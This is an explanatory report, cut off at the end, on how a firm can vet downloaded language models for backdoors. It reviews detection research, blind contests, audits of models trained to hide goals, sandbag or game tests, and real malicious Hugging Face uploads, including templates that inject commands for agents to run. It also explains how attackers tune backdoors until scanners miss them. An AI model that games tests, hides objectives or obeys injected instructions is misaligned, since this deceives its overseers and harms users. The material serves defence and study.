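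The results vary too much between models for the overall rate to be a useful guide. Half of the opening prompts worked on Qwen-3, none on Gemma-3, and one in 20 on each of Llama-3.2 and Phi-4. If one prompt in 20 works on average, a run of 20 has a 64% chance of finding anything, so a repeat of the experiment could easily have missed either of those last two models.

Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2. In one chain, the model listed surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition, and in another it wrote a science fiction story with a surveillance system. The backdoored version set off only one alarm. Hasan and Hossain found that stopping after four rounds would have removed the false alarms and still flagged the same five models. They chose that limit after seeing the results, so other models may need a different one.

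The firm could run this extra test with at most 200 queries. Like the Microsoft scanner, it depends on the model reproducing its fine-tuning data, so both could miss a backdoor that leaves little trace in what the model writes spontaneously.

### Comparing a model with its original

Many downloaded models are fine-tuned versions of a well-known open model. A firm that also has the original can compare the two and search the differences for a backdoor. Most of those differences come from the new skill that the publisher advertises.

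Petrowitsch and colleagues compared three ways of doing this, which measure differences in the weights, in internal activity on ordinary text, and in output probabilities. They convert each difference into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes a model mention whales, a good method should rank "whale" near the top, even without anyone giving the model the trigger.

The weight comparison subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones in each layer and finds the directions of greatest change. To turn a direction into words, Petrowitsch and colleagues multiply it by a matrix that approximates how the rest of the network would transform it before the output. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten words produced with their best version of that matrix included one that named the hidden behaviour. Comparing output probabilities is much simpler and did equally well on backdoors that nobody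 had tried to disguise.

All 12 settings used the same original model, Qwen3.5-4B. The ranking also depends on a word that the researchers chose because they knew the answer. They describe the ranking as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. An auditor would get the lists without knowing which word mattered, and would have to notice that "whale" was odd for a coding model.

They also trained control models on the same prompts as the backdoored ones, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A version of the weight comparison that looks for triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in the controls. A high ranking therefore shows that the fine-tuning data contained an unusual phrase, but not that the phrase does any harm. To find that out, the auditor still has to try the phrase on the model.

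Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, goes directly for the trigger and never runs the suspect model, which is an advantage if running it might be dangerous. The reasoning is that a model which has learned to react to a particular token must have changed the weights that receive that token. Let ΔW be the change in a set of weights and x(k) the internal signal that token k normally produces at that point in the original model. The score

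s(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

measures how strongly the change acts on token k, and Khilar averages it over the matrices that receive the signal in each part of a layer. These raw scores are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same original tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore also computes them for pairs of clean fine-tuned models and converts each one into

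z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k)

where μ(k) is the average score for that token among the clean pairs and d(k) is the standard deviation. A high z means that this model changed its treatment of the token much more than normal fine-tuning would. The method takes each token's highest z over the early layers and reports the top-ranked word or word fragment of at least three letters.

Khilar fixed these rules before applying them to 14 backdoored models with newly designed triggers, which made the models agree with a user's wrong answer. In all 14, the reported token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could probably reconstruct the full phrase from that token within minutes.

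The experiments used models with at most 0.5 billion parameters and a single artificial task, so the method may not work on the models firms deploy. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. False alarms also depend on how a model is trained. An earlier version of the method flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the clean models used for comparison. Adjusting for the overall size of the change in weights removed both false alarms.

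Khilar and Petrowitsch et al. report that an attacker who knows how a comparison works can defeat it, sometimes without weakening the backdoor.

### When no reference model exists

A comparison needs a trustworthy original with the same architecture. Khilar's method also needs about five clean versions of that original, which can be fine-tuned for unrelated tasks. The firm could train these itself if the model is small.

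A publisher who trained a model from scratch has no original to compare it with. Others may not say which model they started from, or may have merged several. If the firm has only a quantized copy, rounding adds differences unrelated to tampering. The worst case is an original that already contains the backdoor, perhaps because its developer collected poisoned web pages. Both models then contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the evidence. The comparison would look reassuring because it shows only changes made after the original's release.

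Without a reference, the firm can only use methods that examine the model alone. It can try to make the model leak its training data, but this works only if the model has memorised the backdoor. Trying candidate triggers one by one works only if the trigger is very short, and feeding the model its own output works only if the trigger comes up in ordinary conversation. Hughes and colleagues designed their benchmark for this situation and conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor.

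### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose that the firm runs the Microsoft scanner on its coding model and gets no alarm. How much safer the firm should feel depends on how likely a backdoor was before the scan. Let π be that prior probability, s the scanner's sensitivity and f its false alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model with a clean scan still has a backdoor is

π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

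The numerator is the probability that the model has a backdoor and the scanner misses it. The denominator adds the probability that the model is clean and passes. With a prior of 1%, a sensitivity of 87.8% and no false alarms, the result is

0.01 × 0.122 / (0.01 × 0.122 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12%

The scan has cut the risk to about an eighth of what it was. If the scanner can't detect the attacker's kind of backdoor, s is zero and the probability stays at 1%. The scanner's report looks the same in both cases.

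The firm doesn't know which case it is in, so it has to estimate what share of attackers would use a backdoor like the ones in the experiments. If half would, and the scanner misses all other backdoors, its effective sensitivity is half of 87.8%, or 43.9%. The table gives the probability that a model has a backdoor despite a clean scan.

| Share of backdoors that resemble the tested kind | Prior of 0.1% | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% |
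|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.3% |
| Half | 0.06% | 0.56% | 5.9% |
| One in ten | 0.09% | 0.91% | 9.2% |
| None | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The result depends heavily on the share of backdoors that are detectable. If only one backdoor in ten were of the tested kind, raising the sensitivity to 100% on that kind would help little. The cryptographic backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe would belong in the bottom row, along with triggers that depend on context. The prior matters just as much, and the 1% used here is only an assumption. A model from a stranger deserves a higher prior than one from an established developer with signed releases.

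The risk also grows with the number of models approved. If the firm approves 100 models, each with an independent 0.12% chance of a hidden backdoor, the chance that at least one has a backdoor is about 11%. If the chance is 1% for each model, it is about 63%.

A second scanner helps to the extent that it catches backdoors the first one misses. If it had the same sensitivity as the first and its misses were independent, two clean scans would reduce the risk from 1% to about 0.015%. But two scanners that rely on leaked training data will probably miss the same backdoors. Combining a leak-based scanner with a weight comparison is likely to help more, if the firm has a reference model.

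The false alarm rate has little effect on the value of a clean scan but a large effect on how likely an alarm is to be genuine. With a 1% prior probability of a backdoor and a false alarm rate of 21%, the highest compatible with the results from the 13 clean models, only about 4% of alarms would be genuine. With a false alarm rate of 1%, 47% would be. The Microsoft scanner's alarms are easier to check than a bare score because the scanner outputs a candidate trigger, which the firm can put into its own prompts to see what the model does.

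All these figures are for attackers who choose a kind of backdoor without considering the scanner. But Bullwinkel and colleagues published their method, so a malicious publisher can build the same scanner, run it on a backdoored model before uploading it, and change the training until the scan comes back clean. The sensitivity measured in the laboratory doesn't apply to that attacker, and the firm should expect its own clean scan to be very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

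## Contests and audits where the searcher does not know the answer

Researchers who test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves can adjust it until it works, sometimes without noticing. In a blind test, someone else plants the behaviour and keeps the answer secret. The searcher can't tune the method to a known trigger or payload, so a success is better evidence of how it would perform on someone else's model. Detectors can do much worse on other people's models. ICLScan was nearly perfect in its creators' tests but missed most of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models.

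### TrojAI

In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a series of blind tests called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's final account. NIST and its partners trained clean and backdoored models for 24 rounds of detection, which began with image classifiers and moved on to text classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors and finally language models.

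In each round, NIST divided the models into three sets. It published the first for teams to develop their detectors on. It kept the second on its own machines and ran the submitted detectors there, without internet access or the teams present. A team could submit about every 12 hours and might gradually learn about the hidden models from its scores, so NIST kept a third set to check for that. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the training data for some of the clean models also contained the trigger, but with normal answers. A detector that only detected an unusual phrase would have raised false alarms on them.

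The main score in later rounds was the ROC-AUC. If D is the number a detector assigns to a model, with higher numbers meaning more suspicious, then

ROC-AUC = Pr[D(random backdoored model) > D(random clean model)]

ignoring ties. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. NIST adopted this measure because early detectors often ranked models well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. The firm in our example has one model to judge and nothing to rank it against, so it would also need a threshold, which the ROC-AUC doesn't supply.

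The hidden models were useful as early as the image round of February 2021, when three of one team's first entries did very well on the published models but poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next entry did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, where it passed the round's target.

Changing the kind of backdoor hurt detection more. NIST took detectors from three image rounds and ran each on the models from the other two rounds. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models they were built for, but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors generalized better with each round. Every team had to do substantial new work to move from images to text. Detectors were also very sensitive to training details such as the learning rate and duration, which a real attacker can choose.

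BAIT, the detector that searches for the payload, scored a perfect 1.00 in both versions of the language model round, and in the second version it did so on the first attempt without tuning. Three other teams also had perfect scores. But all the payloads were fixed sentences, the kind BAIT is designed to find, and all the models came from a single base model with 7 billion parameters.

NIST also admitted a backdoored model to this round only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Members of the evaluation team later tried the four perfect detectors on models that had missed this cut-off. Some scores fell sharply, the worst to about the level of guessing. There were only 12 such models, so the size of the fall is uncertain, and in an earlier round on question answering the same change typically lowered detectors' scores by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker who wants a coding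 agent to leak a password doesn't need a trigger that works 95% of the time.

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem despite the perfect scores. The scores are compatible with that view because TrojAI barely tested triggers that are concepts or the course of a conversation. It also did not test reasoning models or agents, and the firm's coding model is likely to be both.

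The last rounds asked teams to repair models instead of judging them. NIST scored a repair by its fidelity,

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

where ASR is the attack success rate. A repair scores well only if it removes the backdoor and leaves the model useful. On image classifiers, one method reached 0.97. On language models, the best entry on a leaderboard from late 2024 reached 0.52, and its repaired models still had an average attack success rate of 66%. The entry that lowered the rate furthest, to about 40%, also reduced the models' scores on a four-option knowledge test to 25%, which is what guessing would achieve. A firm that finds a backdoor in a language model should therefore replace the model, not try to clean it.

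### Competitions to recover the trigger

TrojAI's detectors only had to classify a model as backdoored or clean. Entrants in other contests had to find the trigger itself. In the Trojan Detection Challenge that the Center for AI Safety ran in 2023, entrants were given particular outputs and had to find the prompts that elicited them. This gave them a large advantage over a firm testing a model, which doesn't know what a payload would look like.

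The following year, *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) described a contest in which the trigger worked on every harmful request. The organisers had trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to refuse such requests unless a secret string followed them. Entrants received the weights of all five models, a clean version of the training data, and a reward model that rated how safe an answer was. They knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did, and they had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. A month before the deadline, the organisers told them that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

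An entry's score was the sum of the five models' average safety ratings, measured on their answers when the submitted string was attached to the prompt. Lower scores were better.

| Strings attached to the requests | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 |
| Best entry | −33.4 |
| Second | −29.7 |
| Third | −20.4 |

Five of the 12 entries finished above zero, and one did slightly worse than attaching nothing.

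Some entrants recovered the planted triggers. Kryštof Mitka, who came second, found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without its exclamation mark. The winning team, TML, found a string for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model that shared no token with the planted trigger and drew out even more harmful answers. The contest rewarded this, but a firm that blocked TML's string would have left the attacker's trigger working.

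Both leading entries exploited the fact that the five models shared an origin and differed in their triggers. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token. Let v(i, r) be the embedding of token i in model r. The distance

‖v(i, r) − v(i, s)‖

should be unusually large if token i belongs to the trigger of model r or model s, because that model saw the token so often in training. TML kept the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances for each pair of models, then kept only those that stood out in all four comparisons involving the model in question. In four of the five models, this reduced 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62.

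Fifty candidate tokens can form about 310 million five-token strings. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about five minutes, compared with 1.1 billion years for strings drawn from the whole vocabulary. TML searched even faster by changing one token at a time and keeping each change that helped. Mitka's list for one model contained only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", and he guessed the rest from the hint about readable English.

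The firm can't make this comparison, because no attacker will supply four more copies of the model with different triggers. Rando and colleagues acknowledged the problem and asked for methods that don't rely on related models. Two years later, Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen without giving the defender any related models, and their gradient searches found none of the planted triggers. The contest therefore mainly showed how much it helps to have related models to compare.

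### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

An auditor has a broader task than a contest entrant, because nobody tells the auditor what kind of behaviour to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that developers use in training, and to hide this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model queries, did not.

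This result is consistent with access deciding the outcome, but it rests on one unsuccessful team, which may have differed in skill or luck. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which mattered more. No team had the weights without the data, which is the position of a firm that downloads an open-weight model. Black-box access was also insufficient in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where the hidden behaviour was deliberate underperformance on tests.

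People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by having AI agents, instead of people, investigate the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to a varied collection of models, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or writing reward functions with a security flaw. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on example conversations and others on documents that described the behaviour.

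Many of these models revealed the behaviour when asked. The researchers therefore collected the revealing answers and had another model rewrite them to remove anything that gave the behaviour away. They trained half the models on only the rewritten answers. For the other half, they also penalised the original answers, which worked better. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing the revealing answers gives 56 models.

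The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the openings | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
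| Dictating how the model's answer begins, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The most effective tools needed no access to the weights. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped with some models, but never as much. Access is useful only to an investigator who can interpret what it provides, so this need not contradict the result of the human game. In one case, the hidden behaviour was writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. A tool identified internal features connected with the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The honesty tool made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead.

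The three best tools also require control over the exact text the network processes. A customer of a hosted service may not have that control, but a firm that runs the model on its own machines always does. Open weights can therefore help auditors even if they never examine the weights.

How a model was trained mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On this second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse. Sheshadri and colleagues had refined their tools on 12 models with the weaker training, which may explain part of the gap. An attacker would choose the combination that is harder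 to audit, and training against confession adds little work for someone who already controls the model.

Most of the 14 behaviours have no secret trigger, so the benchmark is easier than a search for a backdoor. Flattery, for example, shows up in almost any conversation. The closest to a backdoor is a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone. When a tool made the same model write users' messages, the model produced messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker training. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner gets models to output their triggers in much the same way.

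### How much of this applies to the firm

Contest entrants know the models are suspect, an advantage the firm lacks. About half the models were backdoored in the TrojAI rounds for which Reese and colleagues give counts. If a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, nine out of ten of its alarms would be correct in those rounds, but only about one in 12 would be correct at a firm where 1% of the models are backdoored. In AuditBench, every model hides something and the agent must always guess, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms.

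Entrants also set aside weeks or months for the search, whereas an approval team has a deadline and a product waiting for approval. The backdoors entrants look for also work well, and Rando and colleagues poisoned 25% of their training data to make sure theirs did. A weaker backdoor might have been harder to find and still useful to an attacker.

Another limit is that organisers can test only the triggers and payloads they think of. Unlike a malicious publisher, they also don't usually keep rebuilding a backdoor until a finished detector misses it.

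Other conditions made the contests harder than the firm's task. TrojAI deliberately excluded human judgement, and one round gave detectors ten minutes per model, when existing scanners took an average of 50 hours. A firm can run a scan all weekend and have a person examine anything odd. It can combine detectors from different developers, which did better in TrojAI than combining detectors from one team. It can also give an auditing agent a stronger model, more time and several tools at once. However, more attempts bring more false leads. Sixteen runs with ten guesses each produce up to 160 suspicions for someone to check.

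The firm can also reject a model because something looks wrong and choose another, without having to name the trigger. A vague but well-founded suspicion is therefore more useful to the firm than to a contestant.

A firm could run a blind test of its approval process by having one employee plant backdoors in copies of a model, mix those copies with clean ones and submit them all for approval without telling the reviewers. Reese, Rando, Sheshadri and their respective colleagues have released models that could serve for practice, but reviewers might recognise them, and new ones are cheap to make. If the employee planted ten backdoors and the reviewers caught them all, the true miss rate for backdoors of that kind could still be as high as 26%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

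## Malicious models found on public model hubs

Researchers planted all the backdoors in those experiments and contests, but real attackers also upload harmful models to public hubs, mainly Hugging Face. In the cases below, they put the harmful part in a script, a file that runs code when someone loads it, or the chat template. None of these attacks required changing what the neural network had learned.

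### A fake release from OpenAI

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. An impostor repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter then appeared on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. Their only change was to tell users to start the model by running a script.

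The script first ran dummy training code to look like an ordinary loader. A function named as if it verified checksums then fetched a command from a public text-sharing website and passed it to PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool. After several more downloads, the victim's computer ran a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without an error message.

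The command was on another website, so the attackers could replace the malware without changing the repository. A scan of the repository could find only a script that runs whatever it downloads, although that alone is a good reason to reject the repository.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. A firm that picks models by popularity would still have ranked this one near the top. Nobody knows how many people ran the script.

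HiddenLayer reported the repository on 7 May, and Hugging Face removed it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical script, most of them named after well-known models. According to The Hacker News (2026), one of the servers involved was linked to a campaign that spread a different Windows trojan through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. HiddenLayer says the link is possible but unproven. If it is real, the attackers were using a model hub as another place to distribute ordinary malware.

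### Five repositories out of 3.27 million

A security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reported that five were malicious, and that all five contained GGUF files and came from two accounts.

An account called Mir2k published two "uncensored" models with a Windows remote access trojan hidden in the GGUF files. A GGUF file begins with a header and tables that show where each block of weights starts and ends. Software that loads the model ignores anything after the last block, so an attacker can append a program without affecting the model. In one file, Mir2k put half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, which defeats scanners that read only the last few kilobytes. In the other, Mir2k compressed the trojan, which removed the byte patterns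 that antivirus software recognises.

The trojan hidden in the model file did nothing until somebody started it. On 26 November, Mir2k rewrote both chat templates so that the model would begin every answer with a line of PowerShell that extracts the trojan and runs it. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, a Russian news report, points out that chatting with the model didn't infect anyone, because the user still had to copy the line and run it.

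The other account, timdedid, published three models with no hidden program. Their templates check the user's message for the words "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). When the words appear, the template adds a fake system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün notes that these templates resemble the template backdoors Fogel and colleagues built in the laboratory.

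These three models contain real backdoors, with a trigger and a payload, though not in the weights. The trigger is so common that the firm's 10,000 acceptance tests would almost certainly include it. But the tests would expose the attack only if the model ran in a harness with a command line and somebody checked the commands it issued.

The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the count had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed them all, no later than 29 November. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, as Düzgün acknowledges despite using the word "victims" in the report's title, so the number of infections may be much lower. Mir2k's models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and anyone who downloaded them before 26 November got the trojan but not the template that gives instructions for starting it.

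Five in 3.27 million is about one repository in 650,000. That rate covers hostile templates and hidden data in files that were online on one day. It doesn't include attacks that Hugging Face had already removed, such as the fake privacy filter. A search for extra bytes and suspicious template text also cannot find a learned backdoor.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a malicious repository. A few days after the scan, attackers created pages on Hugging Face that advertised Roblox cheats and led visitors to malware on other sites. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports 3,501 demo pages and at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty. A firm that downloads models for its agents would have had no reason to visit most of these pages.

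### Files that run code when loaded

The oldest of these problems comes from pickle, a Python file format. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. Those instructions can call any function, so loading the file can execute code.

In early 2024, the security company JFrog found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that performed hidden actions when loaded. JFrog considered ten of them "truly malicious", according to an Ars Technica article reposted by l33tdawg (2024). Most of the others seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users.

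Hugging Face scans pickle files for dangerous functions, but attackers have found ways around the scanner. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can control the computer. Their creators put the malicious instructions at the start of each file and deliberately broke the file after them. Python executes the instructions in order, so it opened the reverse shell before it reached the break. The scanner reported an error at the break but missed the dangerous functions before it. An unusual compression format probably also helped to hide the files.

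Judging by screenshots of the repositories, the two models stayed online for more than eight months. ReversingLabs, the security company that found them, thought they looked more like tests of a new technique than a real campaign. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

Malicious model files kept appearing in 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (Ali, 2026) reported a fake copy of Qwen2, a popular Chinese model, three days after the fake was uploaded in March. In May, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described adapter files that read sensitive files and contacted outside servers when loaded. Hugging Face had already flagged that repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. A warning on a web page does little to protect a firm whose software downloads models automatically, so the firm should configure that software to refuse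 flagged files.

GGUF files are safer to load. JFrog knows of only one publicly reported flaw through which loading one could run an attacker's code. The flaw was in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, which rendered the file's chat template unsafely in versions before 0.2.72.

### Which checks work against these attacks

A file scanner can look for known malware or check whether the file has the structure it should have. The first method fails once an attacker compresses or rewrites the malware, while the second works even on malware nobody has seen before. For a GGUF file, the scanner calculates where the file should end by adding the starting position of the data section to the end position of the furthest block of weights within that section. Anything beyond that point, apart from padding, needs an explanation. Düzgün released a free tool that performs this check without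 running the model and can rebuild the file without the extra data, leaving the weights unchanged.

Templates are text, so people can review them. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* counted over 180,000 quantized models on Hugging Face in January 2026, of which around 2,600 had distinct chat templates. At ten minutes each, one person could read 2,600 templates in about 11 working weeks. That seems manageable for a hub, though attackers can change a template after the review, as Mir2k did.

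Formats that hold only data rule out some attacks. Safetensors, the best-known such format, stores blocks of numbers and a list of where they are. Loading a safetensors file doesn't run any code, so it avoids the pickle problem. The loader also rejects any file unless the listed blocks fill it exactly, so nobody can append a trojan. But a safetensors model usually comes with its chat template in a separate file, where timdedid's attack would work just as well. The format also wouldn't have protected users who ran the fake privacy filter's script.

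#### Signatures

A publisher signs a model by signing its hash, a short fingerprint of the file. A valid signature proves that someone who holds the private key signed this file and that nobody has changed it since.

The firm also has to know whose key made the signature. A valid signature on the fake privacy filter would have been useless if it came from an unknown key. Requiring a signature from OpenAI's key would have stopped the attack, unless the attackers had stolen that key.

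A valid signature doesn't show that the publisher trained the model honestly, or that the training data was clean. Mir2k could have signed both the original files and the versions with the new templates. Signatures are still worth requiring because they let a firm limit its trust to a few publishers and rule out tampering by anyone between those publishers and the firm. They need to cover the template, the configuration and the loading code as well as the weights.

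#### Pinned versions and origin records

A repository can change after a firm has approved it. Pinning means specifying the exact version, preferably by its hash, so that the firm's machines never fetch a later one automatically. A firm that always fetched the latest version of one of Mir2k's models would have received the full attack without rerunning its tests. Pinning the model before 26 November would have kept out the new template, though the firm would still have had a dormant trojan on its disks.

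Pinning doesn't protect against a fault that was already present at approval, and it delays fixes until the firm approves a new version. It wouldn't have helped against the fake privacy filter either, because the malicious command was never in the repository.

Origin records identify the base model, the training data, the people who fine-tuned the model, and the software that converted it. Matsuoka argues that trust should depend on the exact artifact and on a lineage that others can reproduce, because every fine-tuning, merge or conversion is another chance to insert something malicious. After an incident, the records also help a firm find every model derived from the bad one.

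The firm can easily reproduce some steps itself. For example, it can download the developer's original weights and quantize them instead of trusting a volunteer's file. It would still have to test the result, because Egashira and colleagues showed that weights can turn malicious when an honest person quantizes them. Few firms can afford to repeat the original training of a large model, so the only record of that step is usually the supplier's own account.

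Checking who published a model is the easiest check, and it would have stopped most of these attacks. The fake privacy filter came from an account that wasn't OpenAI's, and both accounts behind the November models were new. A firm that accepts models only from established publishers would have avoided all these models, but would also have excluded many harmless volunteers.

### Whether anyone has confirmed a backdoor in the weights

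Confirming such a case takes more than finding a model that behaves badly. Matsuoka grades the evidence for each step of an attack on four levels. By his definitions, the cases so far would fall as follows:

| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Researchers build the attack on purpose and measure it | The coding models that Zhan and colleagues trained to upload credentials |
| B | An unmodified, released system behaves in a way that matters for security, but nobody has established malicious intent | Released models that follow malicious instructions hidden in documents |
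| C | Investigators confirm a malicious public artifact or a real compromise | The fake privacy filter and the five repositories from November |
| D | Somebody asserts a capability or motive without an observation that others can check | A claim that every model from a certain country has a backdoor |

Each evidence grade applies to a single step of an attack, and grades for separate steps can't be combined into evidence for the whole attack. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation of the models' hacking ability, with no backdoor involved. That is Level C evidence that an agent can attack real organisations, and the fake privacy filter is Level C evidence that attackers upload malicious repositories. Together, these incidents don't show that a backdoored agent has ever attacked anyone.

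Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case that covers the complete path in his model. On that path, a hidden rule stays dormant until an input triggers it, the agent has the authority to act on something valuable, and containment and recovery fail to limit the damage across many systems. This standard is demanding, since a backdoor that stole one firm's password would not meet it. But the learned backdoors whose results he describes also come from researchers' own experiments, which puts them at Level A.

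Timdedid's models, which became public after his review, include more steps of the attack than the earlier hub cases, although their hidden rule is in the template. Nobody has recovered the script the agents were supposed to run, and Düzgün doesn't report that any agent ran it.

### Less secure code from DeepSeek

One well-known observation looks much more like a backdoor in the weights. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, on programming tasks. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned an unrelated subject that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

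The pattern fits the definition of a backdoor, except that nobody has shown that an attacker intended it. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes CrowdStrike as saying that deliberate training to produce insecure code "seems unlikely". CrowdStrike suggests instead that DeepSeek trained the model to comply with Chinese rules on political content, and that the model learned to associate certain words with something negative, which made its code worse as a side effect. Researchers call this kind of spillover from narrow training emergent misalignment.

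The size of the effect fits that explanation. If a model normally wrote vulnerable code in 20% of its answers, a 50% increase would bring the figure to 30%, whereas backdoors planted by researchers often work nearly every time. The size alone doesn't settle the matter, because a careful attacker might prefer a weak effect that is easier to deny. Uren (2025) explains in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that CrowdStrike compared DeepSeek with other leading models. Such a comparison can show that the behaviour is unusual, but not why DeepSeek's model has it. To find the cause, investigators would need the training records or a version of the same model without the political training.

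CrowdStrike also sells security products and benefits from alarming results. To its credit, it favoured the less alarming explanation, but a replication by someone with no commercial interest in the result would be stronger evidence. This finding is at Level B under Matsuoka's definitions.

Matsuoka gives another example in which such behaviour reveals little about intent. In a US government evaluation, testers hid malicious instructions in material that agents had to read. DeepSeek's R1-0528 tried to send out credentials in 37% of the relevant trials, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss in 27%, and the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 configurations in an average of 4%. These results measure how easily an outsider can mislead each agent, and are no more evidence of a planted backdoor in DeepSeek's model than in OpenAI's.

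The firm needs to review code from a model with this flaw just as carefully whether or not anybody introduced the flaw deliberately. An attacker who has read CrowdStrike's report could trigger it by putting a sensitive phrase in a repository.

### Rare attacks or undetected ones

Attackers probably seldom tamper with a model's weights. Ordinary malware starts stealing data as soon as someone runs it, whereas a backdoor in the weights is useful to them only if the victim connects the model to useful tools and the model later receives the trigger. Matsuoka considers malware in a model package easier to make reliable than a backdoor in the weights. Training a backdoor cost under $100 in several demonstrations, but a criminal has little reason to spend even that when a fake repository works within hours.

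Attackers also have easier ways to reach agents. Matsuoka cites a study of 98,380 public agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The study confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630. This rate is roughly a thousand times the rate in Düzgün's scan, although the studies looked for different things.

This reasoning applies best to criminals who want quick money from many victims. A spy who wants long-term access to one company's source code would be more patient, would leave fewer traces, and might value a payload that looks like a programmer's mistake.

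A real backdoor in a model's weights might never be identified, because its effects can look like a prompt injection or an ordinary bug. To prove that it is a backdoor, an investigator has to find the trigger, reproduce the behaviour in a clean harness, and show that somebody planted it. The two pickle files stayed online for more than eight months, even though they were much easier to find than a backdoor in the weights and Hugging Face already had a scanner for them.

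The lack of confirmed cases is therefore informative only to the extent that people have looked. Suppose that researchers scanned 1,000 randomly chosen models for learned backdoors and found none. If their scanner had an effective sensitivity of 43.9%, the figure from the earlier example in which half of all backdoors resemble the tested kind, the rule of three would give a ceiling of

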